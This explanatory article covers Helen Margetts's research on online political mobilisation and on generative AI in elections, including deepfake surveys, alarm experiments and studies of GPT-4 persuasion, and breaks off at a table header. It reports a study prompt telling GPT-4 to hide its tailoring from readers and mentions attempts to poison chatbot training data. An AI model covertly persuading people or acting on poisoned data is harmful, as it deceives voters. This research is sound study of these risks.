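# Helen Margetts on generative AI, elections and threats to democratic processes

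## Helen Margetts and her research on online political mobilisation

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology changes government and politics. She is best known for research on how social media help people organise around political causes. Since 2024 she has also occasionally written and spoken about whether artificial intelligence threatens elections. The worry is mostly about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from written instructions. A large language model is the kind of generative AI that produces text and can hold a conversation.

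People have several fears about generative AI in elections. Anyone can now make a deepfake, which is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Campaigns or hostile states could spread large amounts of misinformation, which is false or misleading information, whether or not it is spread on purpose. Deliberate deception is usually called disinformation. Parties could use a language model for microtargeting, which means tailoring a political message to the recipient's personal attributes. Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn’t*, uses the term "negative persuasion" for hate, abuse and intimidation that push people out of political life.

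### Career

Margetts took a mathematics degree at the University of Bristol, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Helen Margetts*, and then went into industry. The British Academy's *Professor Helen Margetts FBA* lists three years as a programmer at Rank Xerox and three as a systems analyst at the oil company Amoco. She then studied politics at the London School of Economics (LSE). She told Pearson (2025), in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You’ve Got AI*, that it struck her there that nobody ever mentioned computers. She assumed that governments must have large computer systems somewhere and went looking for them, and this search became her doctorate and her first book.

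Margetts held posts at Birkbeck and University College London before joining the Oxford Internet Institute, an Oxford University department that studies society and digital technology, in 2004. She directed the institute from 2011 to 2018. In 2018 she founded the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and ran it until June 2025. She spent the following academic year on sabbatical at the LSE (Oxford Internet Institute, *Helen Margetts*). In June 2026 LSE (2026) announced her appointment as Professor of Political Science and Public Policy and Director of its Data Science Institute, which she is to turn into a Global Institute for Technology and Society.

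### Her statements on AI and elections

Few public statements by Margetts on generative AI and elections are on record, and none from 2023 has come to light. The main one is her 2024 essay, a short piece on the UK general election of that July. The next is the abstract for a Cambridge talk, *How do we protect the democratic information environment in an AI-powered world*, which was scheduled for 29 January 2025 but did not take place. In it, Margetts (2025) said she would report research indicating that hype over AI was having an effect of its own, that targeted political persuasion might be weaker than people had claimed, and that smaller models could persuade as well as larger ones. She saw the real threats as people coming to mistrust all information and becoming afraid to express political opinions online.

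In May 2025 she joined *AI and democracy*, an online panel run by the Constitution Unit at University College London. Her interview with Pearson appeared that September and is mostly about AI in government. The latest item is the abstract of a Cambridge lecture dated 28 January 2026. Two of these items are abstracts, which offer little to quote.

In July 2025 Margetts publicised on Bluesky a set of very large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. She is a co-author of the research, and Kobi Hackenburg, an Oxford doctoral student, is the lead author. Co-authored findings like these are the work of the whole group rather than a statement of her personal opinion.

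### How tiny acts add up

Margetts set out her account of online mobilisation in the book *Political Turbulence* (2016), which she wrote with Peter John, Scott Hale and Taha Yasseri. She restated its argument in a 2019 book chapter and, more briefly, in a prize lecture that Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf published as *Digitization and Democracy in a Crisis* (2020).

Margetts writes in *Rethinking Democracy with Social Media* (2019) that until the late 1990s, people could not take part in politics without joining a party or organised group, going to meetings and knocking on doors. (This is slightly overstated, since people in Britain have signed petitions since medieval times.) Most people found participation too demanding and left politics to an activist elite. Social media then added activities that take very little time or effort, such as liking or sharing a post, following a campaign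 or signing a petition on a phone. Margetts calls these tiny acts of participation.

A tiny act is also visible to other people, as when a signature raises the count on a petition page. Social psychologists use the term "social information" for what a platform shows people about what others are doing. A person who sees a high count has some reason to think that the cause could succeed, and so that joining is worth the effort. Margetts calls this a signal of viability. Each person who joins because of the signal raises the count, which makes the signal slightly stronger for the next visitor.

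Plenty of older evidence shows that people respond to such cues. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018), which Margetts co-wrote, reviews experiments in which knowing what others did made people more willing to give to charity, recycle or vote. The paper also gives a reason to expect a larger effect online. When an act takes almost no effort, an interest in politics matters less to whether someone does it, and a weak cue like a counter matters proportionately more.

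When popularity attracts further support, a few campaigns grow very large, most fail, and few fall in between. Margetts compares this pattern to earthquakes. On the UK government's petition site, a petition needs 10,000 signatures to get an official response and 100,000 to be considered for a parliamentary debate. Over 99% of petitions never reach 10,000, and only 0.1% reach 100,000.

According to Hale and colleagues, petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had needed, on average, 3,000 within their first ten hours. The public hardly notices how much a fast start matters, because news reports show crowded squares and petitions with a million signatures and leave out the thousands of campaigns that failed.

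The theory explains the shape of the whole distribution but little about any single case, and it does not predict which petitions will succeed. In the 2020 lecture, Margetts conceded that she and her co-authors were never really able to establish what made petitions succeed. She treats this unpredictability as a result in its own right, hence the "turbulence" in the title, and calls a politics in which many causes compete without much order "chaotic pluralism".

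The journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued in 2010 that weak online ties could never produce anything like the civil rights movement. Margetts treats the Arab Spring, which followed within months, as an answer to him, but it is only a partial one. She grants in the same chapter that a movement able to fill a square without leaders or a nascent party will usually not last, and gives Egypt as her example, which is close to Gladwell's concern. She claims only that such mobilisations happen, happen fast, and sometimes change policy. Her later work on the subject has remained hopeful. *‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real*, by Dunleavy and Margetts, describes citizens who use social media posts to hold public services to account.

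### The trending petitions experiment

A correlation between a petition's popularity and its growth is weak evidence that popularity causes growth, since a good petition will be popular and will also grow. A redesign of the petition site gave Margetts and her co-authors better evidence. In March 2012 the Cabinet Office added a box to the homepage showing the six petitions with the most signatures in the previous hour. Margetts, Hale and their colleagues had been recording every petition's signature count hourly since the site launched in August 2011, and by February 2013 they had data on 19,789 petitions, so they could compare signing before and after the change. The box might increase the total number of signatures, or it might leave the total unchanged and shift signatures from other petitions to the trending ones.

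The total number of signatures did not rise. In the authors' best-fitting model it fell from about 11,800 a day to about 7,300, though the timing of the break depended on the dates they included, and the novelty of the site was probably wearing off anyway. Signatures did become more concentrated on a few petitions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every petition has the same number of signatures and approaches 1 as a single petition receives them all, rose from 0.85 to 0.92. The number of petitions with more than 100,000 signatures rose from 3 to 14.

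Position in the box also mattered, but only near the top. To separate the effect of position from a petition's existing popularity, the authors compared each petition with its own average over the previous 18 hours. On that measure, the petition in first place gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour than the one in second. Moving from fourth to third added between 0.2 and 2.1 signatures an hour. None of the other steps made a statistically significant difference.

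The result implies that a fair number of people arrive at the site wanting to sign something without having decided what. Hale and colleagues call them "aimless petitioners". They estimate that about 40% of visits passed through the homepage at some point, and from this they work out a rough ceiling for the effect of the box. If all those visitors gave their signatures to the top few petitions, the Gini coefficient could rise by at most 40% of the distance it had left to go:

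(1 − 0.85) × 0.40 = 0.06

The rise they observed was 0.07. They take the match to mean that almost everyone who saw the box followed it, which seems a generous reading. The traffic figures come from a later period than the redesign, the formula is an approximation, and a rise at or above the ceiling could equally mean that something besides the box was concentrating signatures. They had no second site without a box for comparison, and the number of open petitions was growing even as new ones arrived more slowly. The evidence from positions within the box is harder to explain away and points in the same direction, so the basic finding looks sound, though the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

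The Cabinet Office team had expected the box to bring in more signers without changing which petitions they signed. Instead, it changed which petitions people signed but did not bring in more signers. The team had not tested the design on a sample of users first. Hale and colleagues also ask whether popularity counts on the big platforms might be contributing to the rise of populism, but leave the question open.

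### Abuse, falsehood and the evidence for harm

In the 2019 chapter, Margetts says that misinformation, hate speech, threats and extremism can begin as tiny acts and scale up by exactly the same mechanism as a petition. In the lecture a year later, she spoke of tiny acts of "negative participation". She therefore never held that social media are harmless, though she objected that people were asserting enormous harms, even the death of democracy, on very little evidence.

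She goes through the charges one at a time. On echo chambers, where people supposedly hear only opinions like their own, she cites research on Facebook. It found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to limit their exposure to opposing views, and that on average more than 20% of a user's friends who stated a political affiliation belonged to the other party. Social media users also came across more news sources online than non-users. She adds that social media are reducing polarisation, but her evidence is one study of Twitter, which is weak support for so broad a claim.

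The evidence she reports on fake news is mixed. False political stories spread faster and further than verified ones on Twitter, and humans, not bots, were responsible for the difference. About one in four Americans visited a fake news website in the weeks around the 2016 presidential election, but almost six in ten visits came from the 10% of people with the most conservative online news diets, so most of the content reached people who already agreed with it.

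Researchers could measure how much traffic automated accounts produced, but not how it affected votes. In a sample of 9 million tweets from 2016, bots or highly automated accounts produced a third of pro-Trump traffic on Twitter and a fifth of pro-Clinton traffic. Researchers knew least about hate speech, yet Margetts sounds most worried about it, because she thinks it could discourage a whole generation of women and ethnic minorities from taking part in public life.

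Researchers knew so little because they lacked access to data. The platforms hold the data and mostly do not share it, and Twitter attracted so much research largely because its data was relatively open. The limited evidence of harm does not establish that the platforms are safe, and Margetts herself describes the problems as "chronic".

She sorts the public reaction by the five stages of grief, which were first used to describe dying people. People in denial think that technology changes nothing and that online activism is not real politics. Those who are bargaining think the internet will set everyone free if governments leave it alone. Anger, which she calls the dominant view, blames social media for everything wrong with democracy. Depression is the belief that truth is finished. Acceptance would mean treating platforms as a permanent part of the democratic system and building institutions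 suited to them. The scheme is entertaining and a bit unfair, since it treats critics' arguments as symptoms, and the chapter's main strength is its review of the evidence.

Margetts wants research partnerships that open up platform data, and continued pressure from journalists, which she credits with most of the improvements platforms had made by then. She supports regulation, citing the EU's data protection law as proof that it can change how companies behave, but thinks trying to ban encrypted messaging would drive bad actors to places that are harder to monitor. She would also recruit volunteers to check facts, as Wikipedia does, and teach children how to judge news that reaches them without a recognisable brand.

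### Blame, and the link to AI

She objects to the angry view partly because it excuses other people. Her example in the 2020 lecture is the English exam fiasco of that summer. With exams cancelled, the regulator adjusted teachers' predicted grades to fit each school's past results, and strong pupils at weak schools lost out badly. The prime minister spoke of "mutant algorithms", but Margetts argues that the procedure was not very sophisticated and did what ministers had asked for.

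She returned to the theme in the 2025 interview, when Pearson asked whether social media had become an easy scapegoat in the discussion of *Adolescence*, a television drama. Margetts recalled her mother, a social worker, explaining that society looks for somebody to blame when a child comes to harm, and that social workers serve that purpose. Social media, Margetts said, has become "the thing we blame" instead of people or failing institutions. It bothers her that people then feel nothing can be done.

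Margetts herself makes some of the connection between this research and AI. She opens the abstract of her January 2026 lecture, *AI and the Democratic Information Environment*, by remarking that AI, like social media, has become widely associated with democratic decline. In 2020 she had already said that the picture of technology as an unstoppable tide was especially common with AI.

Any further link between the 2024 essay and Margetts's earlier work is inference, since she cites neither *Political Turbulence* nor the 2019 chapter in it. Her complaint about hype resembles her earlier one about anger, and her concern about intimidation continues her earlier concern about women and minorities leaving public life, but she does not draw these connections herself. In 2019 she wrote that automated accounts had distorted social information during the 2016 US election by making it hard for voters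 to tell whose views they were seeing. Generative AI could plainly make such accounts cheaper and more convincing, but she does not discuss social information in the essay. She mentions bots at work in the 2024 campaign and says it is unclear whether AI generated their output.

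## Misinformation, deepfakes and the effects of alarm

Margetts wrote her 2024 essay "The AI election that wasn't – yet" for a collection of short academic pieces on the UK general election of 4 July. She begins with the predictions made in a year when half the world's citizens had a chance to vote and the public had only recently gained access to generative AI. Technology leaders such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were raising concerns about AI and democracy, though Margetts remarks that they really meant AI and the next US election. Commentators still called most of the year's elections, including Britain's, "the AI election".

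Margetts sorts the feared harms into information, which covers a flood of poor-quality and possibly harmful misinformation, and influence, which covers finely targeted political persuasion and large-scale abuse and threats. The division is useful, but its categories overlap, since a fake recording of a politician can misinform voters and also stir up hatred of that politician. On influence, she found that the parties' targeting was unsophisticated and that nobody could say whether AI had produced the abuse candidates were receiving. On information, she found little that AI had clearly caused, and turned her attention to the alarm instead.

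### What turned up in the campaign

Bots were clearly active on X, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. Margetts writes that most of the evidence pointed to Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party, as the perpetrator. The accounts posted a lot of crude propaganda. A BBC project that collected such material uncovered one of them, GenZboomer, whose operator claimed to be a real human but would not talk to a journalist. Margetts says it is not clear that AI generated any of this.

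Margetts's benchmark for a harmful deepfake is an audio clip in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, seemed to express inflammatory pro-Palestinian views. Khan said it had almost caused "serious disorder". She places the clip in the London election of May 2024, though it circulated the previous November, before the Armistice Day weekend. She saw little evidence that people had come across anything as bad during the general election.

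Researchers at the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which is separate from the programme Margetts ran, followed the same campaign and found rather more. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that networks linked to the Russian state had used xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages aimed at British voters. British users had made deepfakes of politicians to troll others, and some had used fake bot accounts to boost their preferred party. They could have done this without the party knowing, so Margetts's statement about Reform may be too strong.

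None of this contradicts her main claim, which is about very harmful deepfakes, not AI-made material in general. Stockwell's centre found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He says this is because AI accounted for little of the misleading content in circulation, compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

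Both researchers, however, had poor data for detecting effects. In *Lessons Learned* (2025), Stockwell asks for better access to platform data so that researchers can assess the most serious campaigns aimed at voters. Margetts had made the same complaint about social media research in 2019. Finding no effect on an election result is somewhat reassuring, but without such data researchers could easily miss a modest effect in a few constituencies.

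### How many people saw a deepfake

The numbers in the essay come from *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Margetts co-wrote. It covered 1,403 UK adults from an online panel, in a sample designed to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Margetts reports that only about 6% recalled being exposed to political deepfakes, while over 90% were concerned about what deepfakes might do to trust or public opinion.

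To arrive at the 6%, Sippy and colleagues showed people a list of six political fakes that had circulated in Britain, including the Khan audio, a recording of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff and an image of Rishi Sunak pouring a substandard pint. They added five fakes of their own, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. Nobody could have seen those, so anyone who claimed to remember one was guessing or misremembering. On average, 9.1% of respondents recalled each circulated fake and 3.5% recalled each invented one. The difference, which they give as 5.7% after rounding, is their estimate of true recall.

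It is therefore an average per fake, and the share of people who had seen at least one of the six could be a good deal higher. If the same people saw all six, that share would be 5.7%. If nobody saw more than one, it would be six times as large:

6 × 5.7% = 34.2%

The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two. When asked directly whether they had ever come across a deepfake of a politician, 34.1% of respondents said yes. (The closeness to the earlier figure is a coincidence.) The direct question covers harmless jokes and foreign politicians, and has no invented items to correct for bad memory, so it probably overstates exposure to anything that matters in a British election. But "about 6%" is too low as a general figure for how many people had seen a political deepfake, even though the paper words the finding in much the same way.

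Respondents answered the survey between 31 May and 5 June 2024, a month before polling day, so it does not cover what people saw during most of the campaign.

A more basic weakness of self-reports is that people cannot report a fake they took for real. Two-thirds of respondents were unsure whether they could spot a deepfake. The list of named fakes partly avoids this problem, because a person who believed the Khan recording could still recognise a description of it. But the list could include only fakes that somebody had already exposed. People fooled by any other fake would truthfully answer no to the direct question.

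Concern was high on every item. The share of respondents who were somewhat or very concerned was highest for child sexual abuse material, at 94.3%, followed by 92.1% for growing distrust in information, 91.8% for the manipulation of public opinion, 90.4% for the spread of deepfakes and 87.4% for effects on elections. Respondents can easily say that a bad thing is concerning, and people can reasonably worry about child abuse images they have never seen. Sippy and colleagues did not ask where the worry came from, so the gap between low exposure and high concern is compatible with hype, but also with a sensible public that understands what the technology can do.

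### Whether alarm does harm of its own

Margetts nevertheless writes that the most worrying evidence of an AI effect in the campaign came more from the hype than from AI itself. She thinks a constant focus on misinformation can lower trust in all political information. She warns that people may stop trusting even the date, time, rules or results of an election.

This is right only if alarm makes people more suspicious of true information as well as false, and if that suspicion spreads from occasional videos to plain facts about voting. Surveys of how worried people are cannot establish any of that. A good test would give warnings to some people at random, show everybody true material and measure who believes it. Ideally, the researchers would return some weeks later and ask about polling dates too.

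In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested the effect of deepfake warnings on Americans in 2020. In one study, about 1,400 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional treatment. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some in each group saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make convincing videos of people saying things they had never said. The warning did not help people tell the two versions apart. It raised belief that the clip was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among people watching the deepfake and by 0.73 among people watching the real one.

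The other study used a real politician. Mitt Romney, a Republican, had promised in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position in his party. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, 24.2% of those who saw genuine footage of the promise without a warning thought it was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who saw it with one. The warned group were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

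This is good evidence for part of what Margetts says, though the experiment's design favoured it. The warning sat directly above the clip, where a viewer could easily take it as a hint about that clip. In ordinary life, someone might read about deepfakes days before seeing a politician's video, and Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how fast the effect wears off. They also chose statements that sounded odd, which are the easiest to doubt.

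Evidence on trust in democracy itself is weaker. For *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gave 1,790 Americans either one of two short articles about disinformation or no article. The alarmist article stressed the dangers. The balanced one cited the same studies but added research showing that false stories reach few people and have limited effects. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales.

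The alarmist article lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points, which only just reached statistical significance, and raised support for restricting speech online by the same amount. It had no detectable effect on support for democracy as a system or on people's willingness to accept election results. The finding on election results is the closest these experiments come to testing Margetts's fear about them, and it goes against her. The paper argues that one article adds little for people who have been hearing warnings for years, and the control group already rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7. It predicts that repeated exposure would have a cumulative effect, which is reasonable but was not tested.

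In a larger experiment, *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages on about 2,300 people in Austria and as many in the Czech Republic. No version changed satisfaction with democracy, whereas the smaller study found a slight drop. The alarmist message increased polarisation compared with the other two. These results are preliminary, and both studies concern misinformation in general rather than AI, so neither settles the matter for deepfakes.

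Warnings do not have to backfire. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's balanced article lowered the perceived threat by 0.81 points and did no measurable harm. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. If that holds up, the right response to Margetts's worry is to change how people are warned rather than to stop warning them.

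Real cases show that this mechanism exists, but not how common it is. In his evidence to Parliament, Stockwell describes a Reform UK candidate in 2024 whose profile picture looked AI-edited. People decided that the candidate did not exist and spread the rumour, and the candidate received online abuse as a result. Margetts does not mention the episode, though it is a better example of harm from hype than the survey she uses. In the US campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there. The Atlantic Council (2024) connects that case with the "liar's dividend", the advantage a public figure gains when fear of fakes makes it easier to dismiss real evidence of bad behaviour.

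About 70% of survey respondents trusted online audio and video at least somewhat, despite their concern. Sippy and colleagues, including Margetts, conclude that the public may need to be more sceptical, which seems to conflict with the argument about hype. Both positions can be right if people trust and doubt the wrong things, but telling everyone to be careful will not fix that.

The evidence so far suggests that warning people about deepfakes can make them doubt a real clip they are shown, but has little or no effect on their satisfaction with democracy. Nobody seems to have tested whether talk of deepfakes makes voters doubt the date of an election.

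### Distrust that AI did not cause

Margetts does not blame hype for everything. She cites a poll in which 58% said they "almost never" trust politicians of any party to tell the truth in a tight corner, up 19 points since 2020. AI can hardly explain much of that rise, because ChatGPT only appeared at the end of 2022 and the question is about politicians' honesty, which people can judge without any opinion on technology.

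During the campaign, Sunak's description of Labour's tax plans kept circulating after Treasury officials had refuted it, and the UK Statistics Authority eventually warned all the party leaders. Margetts quotes a former political editor of Channel 4, who said on election night that the "standard of truth was very low". She says that platforms that run on AI helped to spread such claims but were not the root cause.

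Margetts's claim that alarm about AI reduces trust is harder to prove when trust is also falling for other reasons. She admits that the general level of untruth complicates any assessment of AI's effects. It is also unclear how much of this distrust is harmful. Doubting politicians who are under pressure may be reasonable, but it is a real problem if voters stop believing their polling cards.

### Sceptics and worriers

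Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute and Sacha Altay of the University of Zurich make a similar case at much greater length in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. Voters have loyalties and identities that a new piece of content rarely shifts, and campaigns struggle to reach them in a crowded media environment. Simon and Altay also think part of the fear of AI comes from people believing that other voters are gullible.

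In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025), Simon and Altay share Margetts's concern about alarm. They suggest that voters who think AI has corrupted an election may doubt the result or stop bothering to vote. They add, as she does not, that attention to AI distracts from older threats such as purges of voter rolls, weak campaign finance rules and attacks on the press. They rely on Jungherr and Rauchfleisch for the effect on trust, so their agreement with Margetts adds little evidence. They also concede that overreacting to AI may, on average, do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

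The Turing security centre took that possibility more seriously. In May 2024, Stockwell and Babuta (2024) reported in *Ticking Time Bomb* that of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, just 19 had suffered AI-enabled interference. That is 17%, but the 112 include elections that had not yet happened, so the rate among completed ones was higher. The figure also doesn't measure how much each case mattered.

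They saw no clear sign that AI had changed a result, but they called on the communications regulator Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act before July. They wanted voluntary agreements with the parties on using AI, clear labels on AI-generated campaign material and new guidance for journalists. The Electoral Commission's spokesperson told the International Bar Association, for its article *Technology*, that regulating the content of campaign material would need a new legal framework.

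Stockwell and Babuta worried about confusion over what was real, and about deepfakes that incite hatred of politicians. Babuta later said that malicious content and the fear of interference could be "equally damaging". The centre and Margetts therefore agree on most of the facts and on the danger of alarm. They differ over whether to call for urgent action during a campaign. An article headlined "Ticking Time Bomb" shows how hard it is to do that without causing alarm.

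Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is closer to Margetts. Worsfold (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, reports a talk that February in which Martin told journalists not to suspend their critical faculties just because a story was about AI. He pointed out that electoral fakery is old. The Daily Mail published the forged Zinoviev letter, which tied Labour to the Soviet Union, four days before the 1924 election. Still, he found deepfake audio very credible and wanted platforms to police it harder. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* quotes a July article in which he complained that it had become "too easy—even fashionable" to cast doubt on the integrity of elections.

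Margetts and Martin shared the Constitution Unit panel in May 2025 with Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, according to the listing on Radio and Podcast. The Constitution Unit recommended an essay by Allen and E. Glen Weyl, "The Real Dangers of Generative AI", as further reading. The title suggests a more worried view than Margetts or Martin holds. No transcript or written account of the discussion has been found, so it is unclear how far they disagreed during it.

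### Elections since 2024

By "yet", Margetts meant that the deluge of propaganda had not come, but the tools for it already existed and would keep improving. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?* (2024), the security centre found far more viral AI disinformation in that year's US presidential campaign than in the elections it had studied earlier, though the amount was still moderate.

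More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. Before Canada's, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) put the chance that disinformation or AI-enabled activity would fundamentally undermine the vote at roughly 10–30%. The agency calls this "very unlikely", which understates a risk that could be almost one in three.

That November, Stockwell (2025) described several newer kinds of misuse in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*. Fraudsters were using AI in financial scams around elections. Other people were trying to reduce turnout or making fakes good enough to slow fact-checkers, and some political parties were making these problems worse. People were also trying to plant false material in the data that chatbots draw on.

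The attempts to reduce turnout matter most here because Simon and Altay's confidence rests largely on how hard it is to change people's political views. A fake announcement that a polling station has closed can keep people from voting without changing their views, and it only has to be believable for a few hours. It also undermines the kind of basic information that Margetts wants people to be able to trust. Stockwell catalogues the methods but does not estimate how many votes were lost to them.

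The volume of AI-made political content in the United States was drawing news coverage well before the November 2026 midterms. In April, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that more than two dozen states had passed laws on deepfakes in election season, most of which only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, said that legislators would always be "addressing yesterday's problems". A month after the vote, there is little systematic evidence of how many people saw such material or whether it changed what they did. The change that "yet" anticipated has therefore happened in the supply of fakes, at least in America, but has not been shown in their effect on results.

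Older experiments give some reason to expect that any single fake will have modest effects. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments run in 2020 with 5,724 Americans. Deepfakes fooled people no more than other false reports did, and hurt their targets about as much as an ordinary attack ad. The technology has improved greatly since then, so the finding about deception may be out of date.

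Deepfakes may damage reputations without deceiving anyone. In experiments in the US and the Netherlands, covered in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, deepfakes lowered a politician's standing even among viewers who realised they were fake. This is a problem for the American states that rely on disclosure, because viewers who learn from a label that a video is fake may still think less of the politician.

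## Whether AI messages and conversations change political opinions

In her 2024 essay, Margetts partly attributed the British parties' unsophisticated targeting to the social media platforms, most of which had tightened their rules on targeting political adverts. She also cited new research on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In that research, messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were no more persuasive than its best general message.

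Commentary from Margetts's colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute also described campaigners turning away from microtargeting after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target American voters in 2016. Labour seemed to want the widest possible audience, while the Conservatives concentrated on marginal seats. But parties may neglect a technique that would have worked. Margetts relied on her own experiment for evidence on whether AI makes targeting effective.

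### The microtargeting experiment

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 American adults for ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A web application inserted some of the answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 immediately wrote each person an argument of about 200 words. The prompt included an instruction not to let the reader notice the tailoring. The arguments concerned digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy.

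Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. About 64% read a message tailored to between one and nine of their real attributes. Another 16% read a general message, which GPT-4 wrote without any information about them. For 10%, GPT-4 tailored the message to attributes they did not have, to test whether accurate tailoring mattered. The last 10% were the control group and read nothing.

On average across the four issues, the general message raised support by 6.20 percentage points compared with the control group, the accurately targeted messages by 4.83 and the wrongly targeted messages by 3.12. Each extra attribute used for targeting added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

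The general message therefore did slightly better than the targeted ones, but the P-value for the difference was 0.226. If the two kinds of message really worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 23% of the time. That is too often to conclude that either is better. It is also not proof that they are equal. Working back from the published figures gives a rough 95% range for the advantage of targeting:

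(4.83 − 6.20) ± 2.2 = −3.6 to +0.8 points

The experiment rules out a large average benefit from this kind of targeting, but not a small one. On China and NATO, the targeted messages did significantly worse than the general one, so "just as good" if anything overstates how well targeting worked. On renewable energy, no message had a detectable effect, perhaps because support was already very high.

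### Objections and later tests

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may simply have been bad at tailoring, and that it may write to a stereotype of, say, a Democrat. Readers of accurately targeted messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the general message to say their message would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower bound on what AI targeting could do.

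Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalised persuasion, argued in a letter to the journal that the messages were not personalised enough. They also argued that null results were to be expected from simple demographic facts, and that rich psychological data would be a better test. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first criticism and called the second "puzzling". They wrote that party, age and race strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can get such data, unlike personality scores. They denied having concluded that personalisation does not work. Margetts's sentence in the essay, written three months earlier, does not include these qualifications.

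Some evidence suggests that psychological targeting makes messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that British participants rated political adverts as more persuasive when the advert's style suited their own level of openness to experience, a personality trait. The effect was clearest for real Facebook adverts, weaker for versions ChatGPT had rewritten, and just short of statistical significance for versions by the older GPT-3.

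Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. Their simulation counts anyone as persuaded if their rating of the advert passes the midpoint of a five-point scale. It does not measure whether anybody changed their mind, so the 2,490 should not be read as votes. The researchers defend using such ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

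In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) independently repeated the comparison that matters most for Margetts. They had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on politics in the classroom. General messages, messages tailored to demographic data and short conversations nearly all shifted opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers found no differences between these approaches, although their study could reliably detect differences of around two points.

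Other results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more for charity than general ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than both. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to, but this comparison does not show how much the information contributed. Demographic targeting probably helps a little in some settings, and nobody has shown that personality targeting changes political opinions by much more.

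### Bigger models and longer conversations

If targeting adds little, AI might still become more persuasive as models grow. Margetts was one of six authors of the first large test. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, which PNAS published in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American issues and showed them to people in an experiment with 25,982 participants. They measured a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size added:

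1.26 × ln 2 = 0.87 points

Going from one billion parameters to two therefore adds as much persuasiveness as going from 100 billion to 200 billion, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Even this may overstate the gains for the largest models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters. The best predictor of persuasiveness was whether a model wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The leading models already did so every time, so they had little room to improve.

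That ceiling applies to single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, again including Margetts, studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more.

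Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage, although their experiments should have detected one of this size. They used brief conversations and instructed GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. The models in the larger study often supplied far more facts than an ordinary citizen would, which may explain why the results differ.

The *Science* study varied several features separately, so it is possible to compare how much each one added:

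| Feature | Comparison | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
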